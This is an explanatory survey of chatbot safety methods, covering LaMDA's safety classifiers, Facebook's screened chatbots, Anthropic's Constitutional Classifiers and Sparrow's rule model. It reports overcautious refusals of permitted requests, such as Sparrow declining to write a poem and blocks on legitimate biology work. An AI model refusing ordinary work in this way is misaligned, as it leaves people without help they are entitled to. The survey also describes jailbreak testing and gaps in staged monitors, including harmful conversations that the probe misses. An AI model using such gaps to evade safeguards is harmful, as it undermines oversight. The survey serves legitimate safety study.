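Google had people label LaMDA's replies as safe or unsafe, then trained LaMDA to predict the labels. Software used the predictions to discard replies predicted to be unsafe before a user could see them. This screening was meant to catch cruel or dangerous replies, which a search engine can't detect, though it can help a model correct a date.

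### One model that writes and judges

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA both to write replies and to rate them, whereas many safety classifiers are separate programs. Each training example for writing consisted of a conversation and a reply. Each example for rating also included the name of a quality, such as "unsafe" or "interesting", and a rating of 0 or 1, which LaMDA learned to predict. By the time LaMDA has written a reply, it has already processed the conversation and the reply, so rating it adds only a few tokens of computation.

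For each turn, LaMDA generates several candidate replies. The software discards any whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by this score:

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

*P* is the probability that a reply has the quality in brackets. A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict it. A specific one wouldn't fit dozens of other conversations just as well, and an interesting one is witty, insightful or likely to make someone curious. The researchers gave sensibleness triple weight because this worked well on all their measures.

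Suppose a user asks how to lose weight fast, and the software requires a predicted safety of at least 0.90. The numbers here are invented:

| Candidate | Safe | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eat nothing for a week." | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.2 (discarded) |
| "Pick a habit you can keep, like walking to work." | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3.9 |
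| "That can be hard." | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 3.0 |

The advice to starve has the highest quality score, but the software removes it before ranking, so the user sees the suggestion about walking. If the threshold were 0.97, the software would remove that suggestion too, and the user would see "That can be hard", which is safe but unhelpful.

### What Google counted as unsafe

Google's researchers wrote a list of things LaMDA should never say, following the company's published AI principles. The list has three parts:

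- **Harm:** instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm, sexual or gory content, and advice about medicine or money.
- **Unfair treatment:** slurs, stereotypes, and claims that one group of people is inferior to another.
- **Misinformation:** conspiracy theories and claims that contradict expert consensus, along with opinions likely to cause strong disagreement, such as support for a political party.

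LaMDA's safety rules cover far more than toxicity. They forbid replies that recommend a pension plan, as well as replies that explain how to assault somebody.

To collect examples, Google employees, volunteers and crowdworkers held about 8,000 conversations, totaling about 48,000 turns, with a version of LaMDA that had no safety filter. In some sessions they talked about whatever they liked, and in others they raised a subject they considered sensitive or tried to provoke an unsafe reply.

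Three American crowdworkers then judged whether each reply broke the rules, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". A reply counted as safe if every objective got at least two "no" answers. Each objective had its own vote, so a reply could pass even if all three raters objected to it, for example if one objected to harm, another to bias and the third to misinformation.

The raters found 41,810 of the 48,348 replies (86%) safe. They labelled 5,570 as harmful, 2,560 as biased and 1,260 as misinformation, and some replies received more than one label. LaMDA therefore learned from far fewer examples of misinformation than of harm or bias.

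For the final test, the researchers held back 1,166 of the hostile conversations, which contained 1,458 provocative turns. Each model replied to these turns, and three crowdworkers voted on each reply in the same way.

### Bigger models were hardly safer

These are the percentages of replies that the raters found safe:

| Parameters | Base model | LaMDA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
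| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

Making the base model almost 70 times bigger reduced the share of unsafe replies only from 15.2% to 12.0%, mostly between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning the smallest model reduced its share to 6.2%, making the smallest LaMDA safer than the largest base model. On the 1,458 test turns, the largest base model gave about 175 unsafe replies and the largest LaMDA gave about 70.

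Thoppilan and colleagues had expected model size to make little difference to safety. The base model's training text contains both safe and unsafe examples, so a bigger model gets better at predicting both. The share of factually grounded replies did rise with size, from 45% in the smallest base model to 58% in the largest.

"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" also concludes that increasing model size significantly improves safety when combined with fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is weak. The 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower on safety than the 2-billion-parameter one, and with 1,458 replies, chance could move any of these scores by about a point.

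Google also used the classifiers to choose training data. It scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from LaMDA's original training text for safety and quality, kept the best 800,000, and trained LaMDA to write replies like them. The method resembles OpenAI's FeedME, except that classifiers made the selection instead of labelers, and the replies came from existing online conversations.

LaMDA's 95.2% score therefore reflects the combined effect of the safety screen and the cleaner training data. The base model had neither, so we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributed. The later training in using search tools mattered little for safety, since the largest model had already reached 94.6% without it.

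LaMDA's fine-tuning took a modest amount of human work. The labelled data for safety, quality and groundedness together came to less than 0.001% of the text used in the original training.

### What the safety score leaves out

A reply can satisfy Google's rules and still be bad. When a user said they felt depressed, the base model suggested taking a walk, reading a book or calling a friend, and seeing a psychiatrist if those didn't help. LaMDA recommended stand-up comedy, which "makes you laugh and then you will forget about it". The rules against medical advice may explain the difference, though the paper doesn't say so. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that some of LaMDA's replies in these examples are still problematic, and that crowdworkers' replies were much safer than LaMDA's.

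"LaMDA: Language Models for Dialog Applications" describes merging all the safety objectives into one score as a key limitation. Two models could both score 95% even if one occasionally gives tax advice and the other occasionally gives instructions for violence. A single score also prevents developers from weighting some objectives more heavily than others, as a bank and a children's tutoring service would probably want to do.

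The testing was also weak at finding rare failures. Most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems rather than rarer ones that might be more serious. If a model fails once in every 10,000 hostile turns, a test of 1,458 turns has an 86% chance of missing the failure.

Google wrote its safety rules with American society in mind and recruited all its participants and raters in the United States. Over half of the volunteers who talked to LaMDA were between 25 and 34. The researchers didn't study where raters disagreed, so the majority vote may hide cases where a reply offended one group and not another.

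A classifier that judges one reply at a time, however accurate, can't detect harms that appear only across many replies. Thoppilan and colleagues note that their method doesn't measure, for example, whether a user gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot. They also point out that a model might rarely refer to women as chief executives when discussing management. Each reply could be harmless, and the bias would be visible only across thousands of them.

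### Screening compared with retraining

This kind of screening predates the LaMDA paper. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) already called a separate classifier "a classic way" to make a chatbot safe. In their experiments at Facebook, they also used the same classifier both to screen a chatbot and to retrain it, which allows a comparison missing from the LaMDA paper.

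The classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the software discarded the reply and changed the subject to one of 1,087 harmless topics, such as Cheetos or the singer Gary Numan. LaMDA's method is less jarring because it can show another candidate reply that still answers the user.

Xu and colleagues ran the classifier over the chatbot's training conversations. Wherever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then retrained the chatbot on the edited conversations and ran it without a classifier, an approach they called "baked-in" safety.

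They tested each version on 180 hostile conversations, and three people judged every reply:

| Version of the chatbot | Safe replies |
|---|---|
| No safety method | 55.0% |
| Baked-in safety | 75.6% |
| Screened by the same classifier | 87.2% |
| Screened by a classifier trained on hostile conversations | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a classifier for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

Retraining the chatbot helped a lot, but screening candidate replies with the same classifier did better by about 21 replies out of 180. The chatbot had apparently learned only part of what the classifier could detect.

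The improvement to 94.4% came from better data. The new classifier was trained on most of a set of 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to goad chatbots into saying something offensive. The test conversations came from the same project, which probably made the result better than it would be on other conversations, though hostile users of a public chatbot would presumably use similar tricks.

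With the classifier trained on hostile conversations, the chatbot changed the subject in only 0.3% of its replies to friendly users, who found it about as engaging as the unscreened version. Adding the classifier for sensitive topics, such as politics and religion, raised the rate to 4.8% but improved the safety score by only about four replies out of 180. That gain seems too small to justify changing the subject 16 times as often.

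Even the best screens missed some offensive replies. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, the chatbot screened by the hostile-conversation classifier said it lived in the US and hated it there. Lists of banned words worked much worse than classifiers, because the chatbot could still be offensive using only permitted words.

How well a screen works also depends on the model behind it. Suppose a share *u* of a model's candidates are unsafe, and the classifier misses a share *m* of these and wrongly discards a share *f* of the safe ones. The unsafe share of the candidates that get through is

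$$\frac{um}{um+(1-u)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a classifier misses 20% of unsafe candidates and discards 5% of safe ones. If 12% of the model's candidates are unsafe, about 3% of those that pass will be unsafe. If a hostile user pushes the model until 60% of its candidates are unsafe, the figure rises to 24%, even though the classifier's error rates are the same. Training that makes unsafe candidates rarer therefore also makes the screen more effective.

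A safety classifier can only screen the replies it receives. If all of them are bad, the system can block them or change the subject, but the classifier can't write a better one. Its main advantage is that developers can replace it without retraining the chatbot. Xu and colleagues list as drawbacks that it requires extra computing and complicates the sharing of open models, whose users can remove it. They hoped that chatbots would eventually need no separate classifier.

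### Classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use separate classifiers, now often to guard against much more serious harms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's system for preventing Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is meant to stop *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

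Anthropic writes a list of what is allowed and what isn't, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to generate harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on them. Anthropic can update the training data by changing the list and generating new examples, whereas Google needed people to label every example.

One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads Claude's reply as it appears and estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the reply. LaMDA's software judged only complete candidate replies, which would be awkward for long answers that users want to read as the model writes them.

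This arrangement also depends on the surrounding software working correctly. Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break an early version for prize money. A programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply, so one participant's report at first looked like a successful jailbreak.

In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also used 23.7% more computing and raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Together, these are a heavy burden for a company serving millions of users, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce it in *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

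They first replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the question and the reply together. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous answer in code words, but needs more computing. They then added a second classifier that needs less computing. It checks every conversation and sends only the suspicious ones to the first. In the final version, the second classifier is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

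Much like LaMDA's built-in classifier, the probe saves computation by reusing work the model has already done. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
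|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate classifiers for question and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then expensive classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The saving in computing is large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. Its claim about refusals is less convincing. It reports an 87% drop, from the 0.38% in the first paper to 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues measured only 0.073% for the earlier design, and two of their intermediate systems refused less often than the final one.

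The figure for serious weaknesses is also uncertain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the rate for the system with two classifiers in sequence, they would have expected to find about 1.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Checking in stages has a drawback. As *Exstill* (2026) points out in a review of how the leading laboratories screen traffic, the classifier that uses more compute checks only what the lighter probe flags. In Anthropic's final system, the probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, and the classifier did not check harmful conversations that the probe missed.

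OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy it enforces and has to infer it from labelled examples, as LaMDA's did. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy as input each time they judge a message and reason about how it applies. Developers can therefore change the rules without retraining, and a bank and a tutoring service can use the same model with different rules.

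This flexibility requires a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted as much as 16% of its total computing to this kind of safety reasoning, even though it uses smaller classifiers to decide what needs checking. It also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate than the reasoning approach. Google had collected about that many examples for LaMDA.

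A classifier also can't detect harmful content in input it doesn't receive. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only classifiers on requests hidden in images. Neither blocked any of the harmful requests, because the software removed the images before the classifiers ran.

Developers can add a screen to a model already in use. When Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added a classifier that blocked a known jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

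Safety classifiers can be too strict for people who work in the fields they restrict. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. An average refusal rate can hide this problem. If biology questions made up 0.1% of requests, a classifier could block half of them and still refuse only 0.05% of the total.

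## Separate written rules: DeepMind's Sparrow

Google merged LaMDA's safety objectives into one score, so a racist reply and a stock tip counted equally. In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind instead divided good behaviour into 23 short rules for Sparrow. They asked raters about one rule at a time and trained a model to predict whether Sparrow had broken a given rule. Sparrow also searched the web and quoted evidence. Only staff and paid raters used it, in tests.

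### The rules

| Group | Number of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | 2 | No stereotypes about groups of people |
| Hate and harassment | 5 | "Do not make statements which are threatening." |
| Posing as a person | 4 | "Do not claim to have preferences, feelings, opinions, or religious beliefs." |
| Misinformation and advice | 7 | "Do not offer financial advice." |
| Helpfulness | 4 | "The agent should not repeat itself unnecessarily." |
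| General harm | 1 | No statements that "could be considered harmful" |

The researchers based the helpfulness rules on mistakes they saw in an early version. That version rarely produced harmful language unless someone provoked it, so they took most of the harm rules from published research and then tried to make the model break them. An in-house legal expert helped word the rules on medical, legal and financial advice. Each rule had to make sense by itself, because raters would see it without the others.

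Several rules have exceptions. For example, Sparrow may not give medical advice, but it may discuss medicine in general. When a user who had felt sad for weeks asked whether this was depression, Sparrow declined to answer, but it listed the symptoms of depression when the user then asked for them.

DeepMind chose the rules to test the method and did not try to cover every harm. Glaese and colleagues thought the list would need substantial expansion before anyone used it in a real product.

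### How DeepMind trained Sparrow

Sparrow began as Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter base model, with a prompt containing an invented conversation. In the conversation, a polite assistant answers factual questions, says it has no political opinions, and tells a user with a tingling leg to ask a doctor. DeepMind also used this prompted model as the baseline for later tests.

Raters then provided two kinds of data. For the first, they chose the best of several replies. The researchers trained a preference reward model on about 73,000 of these comparisons, roughly a third of which were originally collected for GopherCite. They added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison so that the model would learn to give off-topic answers low scores. Raters often disagreed about quality, agreeing on the best of three replies 67% of the time.

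The other kind came from adversarial probing. After each conversation, the participant rated whether the model had kept to the chosen rule, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations and used 70% of them to train the *rule model*, a fine-tuned copy of Chinchilla. The rule model takes a conversation, the text of one rule and a question asking whether Sparrow followed that rule, and answers yes or no. Because the rule is part of the input, one model can handle all 23 rules. The software processes the conversation once and reuses the result for every rule, so extra rules add little computation.

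Next came supervised fine-tuning on replies that raters had preferred and on probing conversations in which the model had kept to the rules. Reinforcement learning followed, with this reward for each reply:

$$R = R_{\text{preference}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{\text{rule }i} - \text{penalties}$$

The sum runs over the *n* rules, and the penalties discourage long or badly formatted replies. The training software first put the preference and rule scores on a similar scale so that neither dominated just because its numbers were larger. As with InstructGPT, a KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

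DeepMind trained Sparrow on conversations that began with questions from the ELI5 forum or transcripts of people talking to earlier versions of the model. It also had Chinchilla write provocative questions by prompting it for lists of medical, legal or sexual questions. Sparrow could then continue a conversation for up to 12 messages by writing both sides.

### How the rules affect the choice of reply

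Sparrow ranks its eight candidate replies with this formula:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(r - \bar{r}) \times \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *r* is the reply's preference score, *r̄* is the average preference score, and σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Each *p* is the rule model's estimated probability that Sparrow has followed one rule. The second factor is the geometric mean of these probabilities.

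Suppose a reply scores 1 point above average for preference, and the rule model gives it a 99% chance of following each of 22 rules but a 10% chance of following the rule against giving medical advice. Its overall score is 0.73 for preference times 0.90 for rule-following, or about 0.66. A reply of average quality that is 99% likely to follow each rule scores 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.50. Sparrow would therefore show the first reply, even though it probably gives medical advice.

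LaMDA's software would have discarded that reply before ranking if the classifier had recognised it as unsafe. Sparrow's formula lets a high preference score offset a likely violation, and the penalty for a violation shrinks as the list of rules grows. In this example, the probable violation lowers the score by about 10%. With 100 rules, it would lower the score by about 2%, which is a drawback for a method that DeepMind hoped to extend to many more rules.

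### What happened when people tried to break the rules

Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a specific rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The test covered 18 of the 23 rules, leaving out the general harm rule and the four rules on helpfulness.

Glaese and colleagues plot the baseline's violation rate but don't give the number. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), its announcement of Sparrow, puts the rate at "roughly 3x" Sparrow's, which would be about 24%. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 20%. Sparrow is a large improvement by either figure, but the participants who attacked the model also judged whether they had succeeded, and the researchers dropped any conversation a participant was unsure about.

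To find out what caused the improvement, the researchers trained several versions without web search or reranking. Training only for raters' preferences made the model much more popular with raters, but it also broke the rules more often. Adding hostile conversations to the training reduced violations, as did adding the rule scores to the reward. The version with both had the fewest, and raters still preferred it to the baseline by a wide margin. This is good evidence that the rule scores added something that preference training did not.

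Sparrow's training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, microaggressions (subtle expressions of bias), insults, medical advice or legal advice. In one conversation, a user said someone had slapped them and asked how to sue. Sparrow answered that they could sue for battery, then advised keeping detailed notes of any insomnia or anxiety. In another, Sparrow repeatedly declined to agree that men drive better than women, but when the user said women can't park, it cited an article reporting that men are "officially better" at parking.

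Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons for these failures:

- Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a forbidden answer. DeepMind had not blocked forums.
- DeepMind had collected less data on these rules, to protect raters from harmful material.
- Many of the people who chose the best replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them.

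In both conversations Sparrow was repeating what it had found, which fits the explanation about web pages. The shortage of data is less convincing as an explanation for all five rules. The rules on stereotypes, insults and microaggressions had only about 550 ratings each, but those on medical and legal advice each had more than 1,000. The rules against obviously false statements and threats had fewer than that, 932 and 517, and neither is among the failures.

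Some verdicts were also debatable. A user with a red, watering eye asked whether it could be an infection. Sparrow said that according to the internet it could be, but that it was not a doctor and the user should see one. The participant rated the conversation "probably break".

Following the rules sometimes made Sparrow less useful. It responded to a request for a short rhyming poem about AI by saying that it was a computer program and not creative at all. When a user asked what the lines on your palm mean, it replied that it had no body. These are individual examples, and the researchers found no measurable loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. But MMLU doesn't test poetry, so a model could lose the ability to write it without any change in its score.

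### Specific rules compared with one general rule

Asking about 23 rules is more work than asking whether a reply is harmful, so DeepMind tested whether the extra detail was worthwhile. Participants held 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. They tried to make it break one specific harm rule in half of the conversations and say anything harmful in the other half, where their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. To make violations more likely, the researchers randomly used a weaker prompt in some conversations. Two other raters then judged each conversation against each rule.

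Participants were better at getting Sparrow to break a particular rule when they were told to aim for it. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people seem to have thought to try even though it was on their list.

Raters also agreed more when the questions were specific. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.53 for whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 for whether it broke the general harm rule. Even 0.53 is far from full agreement, and raters agreed least on some of the subtler rules, such as the one on microaggressions.

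The researchers then trained two classifiers on the same conversations. One received a rule along with the conversation, like Sparrow's rule model, and the other predicted only whether the conversation was unsafe. They compared the classifiers by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen conversation with a violation as riskier than a randomly chosen conversation without one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

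| Training data | Classifier given a specific rule | General safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The rule-based classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. Needing less data matters when the data consists of abuse that people have to read. In surveys, participants reported a worse effect on their well-being than from similar work without harmful language in 2.3% of responses after probing tasks and 6.2% after rating tasks.

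The comparison is not quite a clean test of specific rules, because the classifiers also differed in design. The rule-based classifier answered a question in words, which drew on what Chinchilla had already learned about language, while the general one used a new output layer trained from scratch. Some of the rule-based classifier's advantage may come from this difference. The test was also small, with about 160 held-out conversations.

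The general rule helped find gaps in the list. Glaese and colleagues searched the 566 conversations in which participants had tried to elicit any kind of harm, and found at least 19 with harms that no specific rule covered. In five of them, the model gave advice on killing or poisoning people, and in three it gave advice on suicide. In another, it responded as if it knew what a user's husband had been searching for on Google.

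These omissions are surprising, since DeepMind had specific rules against microaggressions and claiming to have a body, but none against explaining how to poison someone. The announcement of Sparrow shows it declining to explain how to hotwire a car, saying it was trained not to give advice that could lead to breaking the law. No specific rule mentions breaking the law, so the refusal probably came from the general harm rule or from behavior the model had learned elsewhere.

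### Bias that no single reply reveals

LaMDA's researchers had already described bias that shows only across many replies. Glaese and colleagues call this a *distributional harm*, and they call a harm that a person can recognise in a single reply an *instance harm*. Sparrow would cause an instance harm, and break its rule on stereotypes, if it said that women don't make good scientists. But the rule model judges one conversation at a time, so it couldn't detect a tendency to leave women out when people asked about notable scientists.

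To look for distributional harms, the researchers used tests in which each question has one answer that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. They calculated this bias score:

$$s = 2\cdot\frac{\text{answers that fit the stereotype}}{\text{answers that fit} + \text{answers that go against it}} - 1$$

A score of 0 means an even balance, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. On Winogender, the test of gender and occupations that OpenAI also used, the score rose from 0.06 for the prompted model to 0.10 after reinforcement learning. This is a small change, from 53% of answers fitting the stereotype to 55%. On the harder questions in Winobias, a similar test, both models were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the correct answer fitted the stereotype, so reinforcement learning did not remove this bias.

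The increase on BBQ is more informative. The right answer to BBQ's ambiguous questions is "unknown". For these questions, the researchers multiplied the bias score by the share that the model answered differently, because biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent. The average score rose from 0.05 to 0.10, with increases in 10 of 11 categories and some of the largest in age, disability and physical appearance.

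Much of this happened because the trained model was less willing to say "I don't know". Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions fell from 87% to 65%. These figures make it possible to estimate what 200 such questions would produce:

| Answers to 200 ambiguous questions | Prompted model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says it doesn't know | 174 | 130 |
| Wrong, fits the stereotype | 18 | 45 |
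| Wrong, goes against the stereotype | 8 | 25 |

The stereotyped share of the wrong answers falls slightly, from 69% to 64%. This estimate is rough because the published scores are averages over several categories, but it suggests that reinforcement learning made the model guess more often without making its guesses more prejudiced. Users would still see about two and a half times as many stereotyped answers.

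Raters may have rewarded replies that gave a definite answer, though the tests can't confirm this. How Sparrow would behave in ordinary conversation is also uncertain. With its usual prompt, the model declined to answer any of the BBQ questions, so the researchers had to add five worked examples to get answers they could measure.

### Who should write the rules?

DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules with help from legal and other experts. All the raters who applied them lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as their first language and had a university degree, and 81% were white. Glaese and colleagues wanted future rules to include the views of users and of the groups most likely to be harmed. Geoffrey Irving, one of the project's leaders, said in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, "It can't just be DeepMind researchers deciding what the rules are,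 obviously".

Separate rules make outside involvement easier in some ways. People can read a rule and object to it, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model. Developers can also change how much each rule counts after collecting the ratings. But Glaese and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to enforce harmful rules, and argue that the people affected should be able to see the rules and share control over them.

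Eugenio Zuccarelli, a data scientist at CVS Health and the MIT Media Lab, raised a different objection in the same VentureBeat article. He argued that nobody can write a rule for every situation, that a fixed rule may be wrong in rare and sensitive cases, and that it would be better for a system to learn its rules and adjust them over time. The missing rule on poisoning supports his first point. But rules that a system adjusts by itself would be harder for the public to inspect or dispute. Sparrow was also less rigid than he implied, since its rule model learned from people's judgements how to apply each rule.

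Even the people who wrote the rules could find them difficult to apply. In one conversation, a user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend and said they would like someone kind, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that the user was looking for a man and that it was "clearly not a male". One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, then withdrew the objection when a colleague pointed out that it hadn't. Another researcher noticed that Sparrow hadn't needed to mention its own gender, and wondered whether people expect chatbots to be female.

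Irving expected a longer list of rules to need a hierarchy, with a few broad rules and many details about particular cases. Raters would still have trouble with it, because a person can keep only a handful of rules in mind. DeepMind never asked anyone to judge a conversation against more than five rules at once.

### Why DeepMind didn't release Sparrow

Irving told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not deployed Sparrow because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". After ChatGPT's success, the company reconsidered. In January 2023, TIME reported that DeepMind was considering releasing Sparrow in a "private beta" that year and was taking time to work on features ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. The research version could already cite sources, so DeepMind presumably wanted to improve this feature. Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported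 that a wider release was still expected in March.

It didn't happen. In April, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI laboratory, and the combined organisation began building Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who led it, told TIME later that year that Sparrow had not come out "as a stand-alone model" but that his teams had used what they learned from it about following rules. He said they had reduced an error rate from 10% to 1%, but not which errors or which test he meant, so these figures can't be compared with Sparrow's 8%. Sparrow may well have influenced products that people used, but there is no public record of how Sparrow itself performed in general use.

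### Written principles in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use written criteria widely, though often without asking people to judge each rule. In December 2022, three months after the Sparrow paper, Anthropic had a model apply a written constitution. DeepSeek uses rubrics in a similar way for DeepSeek-V4, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models screen messages using a written policy supplied as input.

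A reward model in *RLBFF* (2025) is close to Sparrow's rule model. It takes a prompt, a response and a principle, and predicts "Yes" or "No" according to whether the response satisfies the principle. The user of the model can supply a different principle each time. The reward is

$$R = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

The reward is about 2.2 if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% and "No" 10%, 0 if they are equally likely, and −4.6 if "Yes" has 1% and "No" 99%. A confident verdict therefore affects this reward much more than it affected Sparrow's reranking score, which averaged a probability between 0 and 1 for each rule.

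The *RLBFF* researchers also trained a version that reasons step by step before answering. It was about a hundred times slower, so they trained it only once, after using the faster version to find the best data. Sparrow's rule model judged replies without writing out any reasoning, which made it fast enough for DeepMind to check every reply against every rule during training.

The term "rule-based reward" has since acquired another meaning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) uses it for automatic checks like those DeepSeek used to train R1. These checks have no learned parameters and always give the same result for the same input, but they work only where a program can decide what is right. No such program can decide whether a remark is a microaggression. Sparrow's raters often couldn't agree on that either, and the rule model learned only from their ratings.

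## Helpfulness against harmlessness: Anthropic's first assistants

Anthropic let crowdworkers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful, whereas Sparrow's raters judged replies against specific rules. Anthropic also collected judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. The resulting assistants were much less harmful than ones trained only to be helpful, but some early versions gave stock replies to any question that seemed sensitive.

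### What "helpful, honest and harmless" meant

Askell and colleagues set out the three aims in December 2021. A *helpful* assistant attempts the task concisely, asks for any details it needs and redirects misguided requests. If a user wants to build a website in assembly language, which is meant for low-level programming, it might suggest a different approach. An *honest* assistant gives accurate information, including about what it can do, and is calibrated, so when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. A *harmless* assistant avoids offensive language, recognises and refuses dangerous requests even when the user disguises them, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. They note that people and cultures differ about what is harmful, and that whoever deploys an assistant has to take responsibility for the definition.

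Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict in a single request. In an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. Working instructions would help the user but harm the neighbour, and a flat refusal would give the user nothing. A model trained only to be helpful agreed at once and named an app for the job.

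### Training a model to behave as if it had a prompt

Anthropic's first assistant was a base model with a long prompt of invented conversations. The assistant never refused a dangerous request in these conversations, but the model often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, apparently by generalising from the polite character it was imitating.

A 4,600-word prompt takes up space that the user's conversation could use, and the model has to process it every time. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt would avoid this, but it has a different effect from prompting. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on it learns that such lists are common but doesn't predict that a new text will start with 64.

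The researchers therefore used *context distillation*, which trains a new model to make the same predictions without the prompt that the original model makes with it. Training minimises this loss:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

*C* is the prompt and *X* is ordinary text. The original model, *p₀*, is given the prompt followed by the text, and the new model, *p_θ*, is given only the text. *D*_KL is the KL divergence between their predictions. Suppose the original model, with the prompt, gives a polite next word a probability of 90% and a rude one 10%, while the new model gives each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It falls to 0 when the new model's probabilities match the original's.

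Distillation worked almost as well as the prompt, with contractors preferring the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time. Without either method, bigger models wrote more toxic text. Both methods reduced toxicity, and when the opening text was toxic, the reduction was larger in bigger models. The prompt seemed to confuse small models, which wrote worse code with it, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code with it.

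### Two separate sets of judgements

For the second assistant, in April 2022, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at every turn. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or help with a piece of text and chose the better reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *more harmful* reply. The conversation continued from the chosen reply, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better and harmlessness conversations worse.

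| Model the crowdworkers talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same, with reranking | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about once a week | 22,000 | 0 |

At first, about 20 prolific workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic chose which workers to keep by checking how well they wrote, assuming that good writers would be good judges. Its researchers agreed with the workers on only about 63% of comparisons, a level of agreement the paper calls poor.

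The helpfulness and harmlessness datasets trained reward models toward opposite preferences. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because a model that has learned to reward direct answers will also reward directions for breaking into a wifi network. Reward models trained on both could learn when to apply each preference, and larger ones did so more reliably. Giving the harmlessness data ten times its normal weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest reward model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

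### Retraining on fresh data

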